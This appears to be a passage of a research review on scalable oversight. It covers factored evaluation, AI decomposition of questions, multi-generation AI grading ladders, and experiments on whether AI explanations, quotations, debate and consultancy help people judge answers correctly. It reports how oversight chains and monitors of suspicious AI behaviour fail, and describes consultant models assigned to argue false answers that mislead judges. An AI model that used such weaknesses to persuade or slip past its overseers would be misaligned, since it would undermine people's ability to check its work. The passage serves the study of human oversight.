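The research organisation Ought tested whether a group of people can judge a whole argument when each of them sees only one step. It called this approach factored evaluation, part of a wider programme on factored cognition, the idea of breaking thinking into small, separate tasks. In Ought's (2020) experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

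Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true. When judges saw trees with two levels of evidence, the procedure passed 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It classified 69% of claims correctly, compared with 65% for one level of evidence and 55% for none, which was no better than chance. But Ought chose the scoring rules for each depth after seeing the results, and with other rules the accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. Judges also often disagreed widely about the same step. These results show that the procedure can catch some bad arguments, but they don't show that deeper trees work better.

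The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Under one set of rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. According to one of the false claims, the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic approach to history had spread. The smaller claims covered the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The flaw was in how these claims were combined, and the opposing expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. The procedure also rejected true claims when the evidence was the overall effect of a passage. For example, a paragraph can make it obvious that a critic loved a film even if no sentence in it says so.

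A newer paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested this approach on 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence. The model split the questions into an average of about nine parts and answered each part. People without specialist training then supplied answers where the model was unsure, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

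Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on questions that needed a web search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough, since only about 15 of the 191 questions came from the science set. The largest gain is also weak evidence about human judgement. On the long texts, the model referred just 0.5% of the parts to people, so most of that gain probably came from the model.

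Splitting made no difference on three sets of conversations in which people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. The model had divided up the topics of the conversations. When the suspected AI was giving gardening advice, the model asked people about gardening and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest instructions that keep the original question in view, which might well fix this failure. The mere addition argument poses a different problem, because everyone can know the original question and still find no smaller question that contains it.

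### Letting each generation grade the next

Philosophy may need judges who can assess a whole argument, even if they could not have written it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan for using such judges, called the escalating ladder. It relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Many readers can tell that Parfit's work is excellent, though very few could match it.

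Human philosophers would grade AI systems, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill in reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views, although an absurd enough conclusion would still count against an argument. Developers could also train several separate lines of AI systems and trust conclusions more when the lines agreed on them.

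In amplification, people, or models that imitate them, take part in every round. On a ladder where each generation of AI chooses the next, people grade only the first generation and have to trust all the later ones. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing a better successor, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 60%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It calculates how well a similar chain of overseers performs when each supervises a stronger system. Even with the best number of levels, the chance of success in its examples was below 52% when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and it fell further for stronger systems. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%.

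Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges two main weaknesses. First, the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to do it, and amplification would then stop working. Bentham's Bulldog would find that a bit surprising, since recognising good work seems to be easier than producing it in many fields. Second, philosophers who reason equally well might never agree. The ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case growing competence would lead to several conflicting moral views. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI could even in principle find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

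The second weakness seems more serious. One AI might brilliantly defend the Repugnant Conclusion, another a critical level of welfare, and a third Temkin's view. A grader who rewards skill and ignores conclusions should give all three top marks, and the overseer would still not know which premise to reject.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman as arguably more promising. Developers would build AI systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test which systems do best on questions with checkable answers, then ask those systems the philosophical questions. The overseer could rely on the systems' track record, but that record would come from mathematics, science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog notes that good reasoning in those fields may not be enough in ethics if the right answer depends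 on starting with the right intuitions.

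## Do AI explanations produce understanding, or only confidence?

Teaching overseers to follow an AI's arguments works only if the AI's explanations improve their understanding. People often report that explanations help, but researchers measure understanding in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four ways to measure understanding

Suppose an AI has explained the mere addition argument to an overseer. A researcher could use any of these methods to find out whether the overseer understood it.

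| Method | What the overseer does | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | Rates "I understand this argument" from 1 to 7 | People can feel that they understand when they don't |
| Catching errors | Judges several versions of the argument, some with a mistake in them | Someone who rejects everything catches every error |
| Predicting the AI | Guesses what the AI would conclude if everyone in world B were at 70 | The overseer may learn the AI's habits without learning whether it is right |
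| Transfer test | Works out, without the AI, what changes if everyone in B is at 70 | The overseer may have known the answer already |

A transfer test comes closest to measuring what an overseer needs. Self-report is the easiest method, and many studies of AI explanations use only that.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-reports of understanding tend to be too high. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

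1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

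People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. They had overestimated it more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. An overseer who has learned the terms "total welfare", "average welfare" and "critical level" could easily make this mistake. Another suggested cause is that nobody is sure what a complete explanation would contain, so people have trouble noticing the gaps in their own.

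Some of the drop in the second rating may come from people becoming more modest in general, rather than from finding a particular gap in what they know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

AI could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for what they already know. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which people felt they understood a topic well even after an explanation that presented common misconceptions as science.

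*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI. 107 people recruited online played lenders on a fictional loan platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanations used colour to show how much each fact about a borrower, such as having three or more dependents, had raised or lowered the prediction. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

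| Stage | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output in eight new cases | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 |

On average they got 2.7 of the eight right, when guessing would have produced 1.9. Their ratings changed little when they wrote an explanation or took the test, and changed much only when they saw their results. Another 40 people took part with a moderator present and spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations. Their ratings fell when they wrote down how the model worked, but they still got only 2.9 right. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so it is unclear whether they learned anything from them.

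If overseers react like these participants, someone will have to both test them and tell them their scores. For a value argument, those scores can measure only how well they understand how the argument works, not whether they are right about its conclusion.

### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people catch an AI's errors on problems they can follow to some extent but mostly cannot solve. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

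The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right. A third saw the reasoning trace, the text that the first model wrote while working on the problem, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

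| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy should equal the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The published figures differ from that average by up to about a point, so differences that small mean little.

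According to the paper's abstract, only arguments on both sides genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy can't support that claim, because people who saw traces were just as accurate. The claim depends instead on which answers each group accepted. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But summaries had a smaller effect of the same kind, and people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. Judging by the gap between the two acceptance rates, all four kinds of explanation helped, and traces helped as much as arguments on both sides.

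The two-sided format did produce the fewest accepted errors, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But the sample is too small to make much of this. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about seven percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference this large.

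After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 57% of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. With arguments on both sides the pattern reversed, and participants judged more answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful (64% against 51%). Explanations that seem clear may therefore inform people when they cover both sides, but mainly persuade them when they cover only one. Because participants themselves chose which explanations to call helpful, this is only a hypothesis worth testing.

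In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, with 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

When there were no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants became more confident in both cases, and they rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. About two thirds or more wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw only an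 answer, compared with 28% when they also saw an explanation. This is a bad sign for teaching, because an overseer who feels satisfied stops asking questions that might have exposed gaps in their understanding.

Sources worked better than explanations. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Contradictions in an explanation also lowered agreement with wrong answers, from 83% when the explanation was consistent to 70% when it contradicted itself. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half.

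Palod and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the experimenters changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was.

Palod et al. and Kim et al. measured how well people judged the answers they were shown. Neither team tested whether participants had learned any physics or biology they could use on the next question.

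### Does the content matter?

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, found that AI-written explanations raised both perceived understanding and trust. They showed 128 people charts of which factors influenced a model's prediction, in seven settings such as credit risk and factory inspection. Everyone saw the charts both with and without a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

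Statistically, perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust. But the study measured each with a single self-rating and had no comprehension test, so it doesn't show whether people really understood more. The explanations also gave people other reasons to trust the model. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so participants read in one explanation that similar images had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A sensible reader would trust the system more after learning that, without knowing any more about how it works.

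A placebo can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of merely having one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote an explanation of each forecast, and judges estimated roughly how large the forecast's error was. All the judges had the underlying figures. Some also saw the right explanation, some saw a placebo written for a different week, and some saw no explanation.

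The judges, two AI models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) standing in for non-expert readers, were 45.0% accurate without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. These differences were within chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence whatever the text is about. The results fit that conclusion, but the effect is small, and for the mismatched explanations it narrowly missed statistical significance. Human readers might also react more or less strongly than the models did.

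A much larger effect appeared when the researchers corrupted the data on past electricity use, so that the forecasts were no longer reliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations had described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. Similarly, an AI could explain clearly and accurately how a conclusion follows from a false premise, and the clarity might make overseers less likely to examine the premise.

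### Learning to predict the AI

The best case for explanations here comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), in which 28 volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They guessed first after seeing a yes-or-no question and the model's answer to it, and again later with the model's explanation of that answer. They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

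Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 15 correct predictions in 700. It rose from 76% to 82% on follow-up questions that the researchers made by adding background facts to the original question, but hardly changed on follow-ups written by an AI. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule the model would use again, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes explanations misled. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly assumed that the model would call police work dangerous.

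Hong and Roth conclude that explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour even if they don't faithfully describe how it reached its answer. That seems right, but the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. The same kinds of explanation improved AI judges' accuracy much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Perhaps the explanations contained helpful information that people failed to use. But the comparison is inexact because the AI judges could decline to guess, and part of their gain may come from declining less often.

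Being able to predict an AI's answers helps an overseer. Someone who learns that an AI always prefers the world with more total welfare can guess what it will say about many new cases and look closely at those where total welfare seems a poor guide. But they may still be unable to say whether total welfare is what matters. Chromik and colleagues also tested prediction, so the low scores show how little the participants had learned about the loan model rather than about lending.

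The only transfer test in these studies used AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues gave them five worked examples, with or without explanations, then a new forecast with no explanation. Accuracy was 40.5% for judges whose examples included explanations and 36.4% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Confidence was the same in both groups. If that result holds for people, removing the explanation before asking for a judgement might let them keep whatever they learned from it without the extra confidence.

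### Easy decisions and hard ones

An overseer can only use an explanation to catch an error if they have something to compare it with. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) suggests how much this matters. In the experiment, 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with advice from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

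To measure how hard each biography was, the researchers found the share of people, a, who chose the most popular answer without AI help. They then calculated

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

With five options, a cannot be lower than 0.2, so d runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people agree no more than they would by guessing. If 84% agree, d is 0.2, and if 52% agree, d is 0.6.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. The benefit shrank with difficulty, and on the hardest biographies people who saw highlights accepted wrong answers slightly more often. This is probably because people who already had an answer in mind could see that the highlighted words didn't support the AI's answer, while people who were unsure had nothing to check the highlights against. The pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but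 not for accuracy. Highlighted words are also a very limited kind of explanation.

A maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Zhang, Buchner and colleagues discuss, had instead found that explanations reduced over-reliance on harder tasks. But a complex maze is hard only because it takes effort to solve. It has one clear solution, and someone who is shown a route can quickly check whether it runs through a wall. The biographies were hard because several answers seemed plausible, and reading for longer would not have settled which was right.

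Palod and colleagues provide a later test, because they asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who already knew the answer were most accurate when they saw the AI's answer alone (80%), and arguments on both sides seemed to make them worse (62%). Those who could not solve the problem judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. So in this study explanations helped with hard problems but not with easy ones. The first group was probably small, since the researchers had recruited people who would find the problems too difficult. Still, the results for the others make it unlikely that explanations help only people who know the answer. Unlike a highlighted word, a worked physics solution has steps that readers can check one at a time, even if they could not have found the solution themselves.

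An AI's explanation of the mere addition argument can help an overseer check the sums or notice a gap between two steps. But when the overseer has to decide which of the four natural answers to give up, the explanation gives them no independent answer to check their choice against. If they feel more confident after reading it, that could be because they now see what they would lose with each option, or only because the explanation was well written. Their rating of their own understanding would not show which.

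## Which kinds of AI help make human reviewers more accurate?

An AI can help a reviewer without explaining anything, by handling the easy cases itself, finding quotations for the reviewer to read, or arguing against another AI while the reviewer watches. On questions with known answers, some kinds of help have made people more accurate and others have made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. Their reviewers checked facts in text written by Google's Gemini model.

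### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "Phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct.

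An AI fact-checker then judged the same sentences in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It picked out short quotations from the results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The team ran this procedure 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that produced that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced "accurate", for example, the confidence was 61%.

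The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time.

But the AI did badly where its confidence was low. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, and it got only 60.5% of those right. The majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3% of them. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

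This method, hybridization, works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people are more accurate than the AI on the cases that are hard for it. Both conditions held here. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but hybridization also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

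The first condition is hard to check for value arguments. A developer could ask an AI 50 times whether Parfit's world B is better than world A and count how often it gives the same answer. But without known correct answers, nobody could tell whether the AI's consistent verdicts are right more often than its inconsistent ones. Jain and colleagues themselves name moral reasoning as an area where there may already be no good way to get correct labels.

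### Quotations helped, verdicts did not

Next, the team tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. They compared ten conditions, with a separate group of about 72 people in each:

- one group had no AI help;
- one saw the AI's search results;
- one saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, which the researchers call evidence;
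- six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence;
- one saw a short debate, made of two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Only the search results with quotations clearly improved reviewers' accuracy. The table compares this kind of help with no help and with a version that added the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

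| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people about 15 points more accurate than unaided reviewers when the AI was right, and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

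Quotations chosen by a mistaken AI did not mislead people. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful evidence and then reasoned badly from it. People who see only the evidence can still reach the right conclusion, but also seeing the AI's reasoning can lead them to the wrong one.

The debate condition did not make reviewers more accurate (64.9%), but it was a poor test of debate. Nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and the two AIs never answered each other. Reviewers also had twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored it.

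In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check claims using either search results or AI explanations. People with explanations were faster and about as accurate as those with search results, but they trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this problem. However, neither this approach nor showing explanations and search results together was clearly better than search results alone.

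People also seem to want evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as their most useful source. However, they used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, which suggests that explanations may draw people away from the evidence. People who trusted the AI more also relied more on its explanations. Because everyone in the study could open the documents, we can't tell from it how much access to them improved decisions.

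Reviewers can still benefit from seeing an AI's verdict. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students, who checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within the time limit. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Half of the students saw the AI's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation and quotations from the case file. Their average accuracy was about 94%, compared with 88% for the other students, and they took a quarter less time.

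The main difference from the Google DeepMind study is probably how accurate the AI was on the cases people saw. The legal assistant was correct about 93% of the time and beat the unaided students on every requirement, whereas Jain and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which the AI did worse than people. Relying on an AI helps when it is more accurate than the person using it and hurts when it is less accurate. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of help did better than quotations alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

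The legal verdicts were also easy to check. If the AI said that a complaint gave the date of the last payment, the student could look at the quoted sentence and the page it came from. Even so, some students accepted wrong verdicts on questions that unaided students got right. AI help made the students much more accurate overall, but they were only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance.

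### How much did practice add?

Jain and colleagues got their best result by combining hybridization with quotations. In a further wave of the experiment, several people saw the quotations and rated each hard sentence, and their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. Using these verdicts for the 280 hard sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for hybridization with unaided people.

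Part of that increase may have come from practice. Jain and colleagues opened this wave to everyone who had taken part before, but compared the results with ratings that unaided people had made in the first wave. They acknowledge this, and their next experiment makes a practice effect look likely.

The researchers later retested people from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience, with and without help. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones. That 6.8-point gain on the hard sentences was slightly larger than the gain quotations had given less practised reviewers. Hybridization now reached 90.3% accuracy with unaided people and 90.5% with people shown quotations, so the quotations no longer made a noticeable difference to it.

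When these more practised reviewers saw the AI's full output (its reasoning, verdicts and confidence as well as the quotations), their accuracy on the hard sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise overseers' competence, because experience seems to have helped about as much as the best AI assistant, and people could apply what they had learned even without the AI. It also means that developers can't assume an assistant that helps beginners will keep helping them as they improve. The tool might need to show them less as they learn.

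The evidence for practice is weaker than the evidence for quotations, partly because the study did not randomly assign people to practise. If weaker reviewers dropped out between waves, average accuracy would have risen even if no individual had improved. The study also does not separate the different things reviewers may have learned from practice, such as how to search better or what counts as "accurate".

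Paying people more did not have the same effect. In a side experiment, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but their overall accuracy barely changed and they still relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. This suggests that laziness was not the only cause, at least at that level of pay.

Practice could plausibly help with parts of value arguments too. A teacher could show overseers many arguments, some with a hidden shift from "no worse than" to "at least as good as", and score how often they notice it, so they could use the feedback to improve. But the teacher couldn't score their decisions about which premise of the mere addition argument to give up, so overseers couldn't tell from a score whether practice was helping.

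### Debate in front of human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate more fairly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 participants in total, using ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about.

For example, participants might first say whether they believed supersonic aircraft had ever existed. They would then choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or that it had funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The first statement is true. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again.

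In the consultancy group, people instead questioned a single copy of the model, which the researchers had told to defend either the true statement or the false one. A third group read a debate, then answered a question on a related subject the debate had not covered.

| Group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% to 68% |
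| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57% to 73% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% | 53% to 57% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. This rules out the possibility that the debate merely confused people into answering at random, which would also have raised the group's accuracy because it started below 50%. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet people's confidence rose more than it did with debate.

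The true effect of debate is probably smaller than the 16-point gain in this group. Carro and colleagues ran two other experiments in which people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one and 4 points in the other. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about 10 points is still worthwhile, but these judges were wrong about four times out of ten even after reading the debate.

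Debate helped people who started with the wrong general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. People who started with the right belief improved from 62% to 70%.

The related question comes closest to testing whether people learned something they could use elsewhere. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions went from 50.56% to 58.43%, but this does not establish that the benefit of debate carried over to them, as the paper says it did. The paper's statistical test compared the final accuracy with guessing. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if people had only been guessing, was 1.0 after a correction for the number of tests.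 Without the correction it would have been about 0.14, still weak evidence.

Carro and colleagues point out that these people did about as well as those who answered the debated question. But with so few participants, the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction. People also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the second question may just have been easier. Even a clear gain might only have meant that people had learned one general fact, that supersonic airliners once flew. Applying a pattern of reasoning to a new case would be a harder test.

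Combining people's answers helped more. After the experiment, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote within each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, although that final figure reflects only two more correct groups than ordinary voting. Discussion did not help in the experiment where people talked about the debate with each other, as 63.0% had the right answer before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

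### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics, on which people were unlikely to hold strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose a divisive one, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judges could question them over three rounds.

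Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Because each person judged several claims, there are fewer independent observations than sessions.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of mainstream judges from 63.4% to about 56%. Much of the fall came from mainstream judges who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of them kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same position. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was only 4.7 points and could have been chance.

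Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultants left judges so overconfident that they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

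### How often is the adviser wrong?

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant's side, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Most people who use an AI instead get the answer it selects itself, which is usually right.

The figures in Rahman and colleagues' study show how much this matters. After hearing from a consultant who was right, judges were right about 84% of the time. After hearing from one who was wrong, they were right about 37% of the time. With roughly equal numbers of each, the average was 60%. If consultants had been right three-quarters of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the average would have been

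0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%,

which is slightly better than debate's 70.1%. People would probably also have trusted such a consultant more, and anyone who accepted its every answer would have scored 75%. So the experiment shows that debate beats an adviser who is often wrong, but not that it beats asking a good model what it thinks.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right.

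In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could chat freely with an AI model before giving a final answer. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, and they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant, and neither group was more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

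When the AI's own answer was wrong, though, people who had read the arguments for both sides were clearly more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the AI was wrong too rarely for the benefit to change the overall result much. But the finding fits that of Palod and colleagues, who saw people accept wrong answers less often when given two-sided explanations.

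The second study gave people far more time, about 20 minutes per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their search. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert to useful information, so better guidance might have helped.

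Searching the web made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Once people had seen the AI's answer, finding support for any part of it may have made the whole answer seem more likely. This still happened in the second half of the study, when participants earned $15 for every correct answer.

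Ten other people answered the same questions with a search engine and no AI. They were also right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answer. Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion, but hours of human effort here added almost nothing to an answer that was available at the start.

The four main studies set very different standards for success:

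| Study | Accuracy from always accepting the AI's answer | Accuracy with the help tested | What the AI had that people lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
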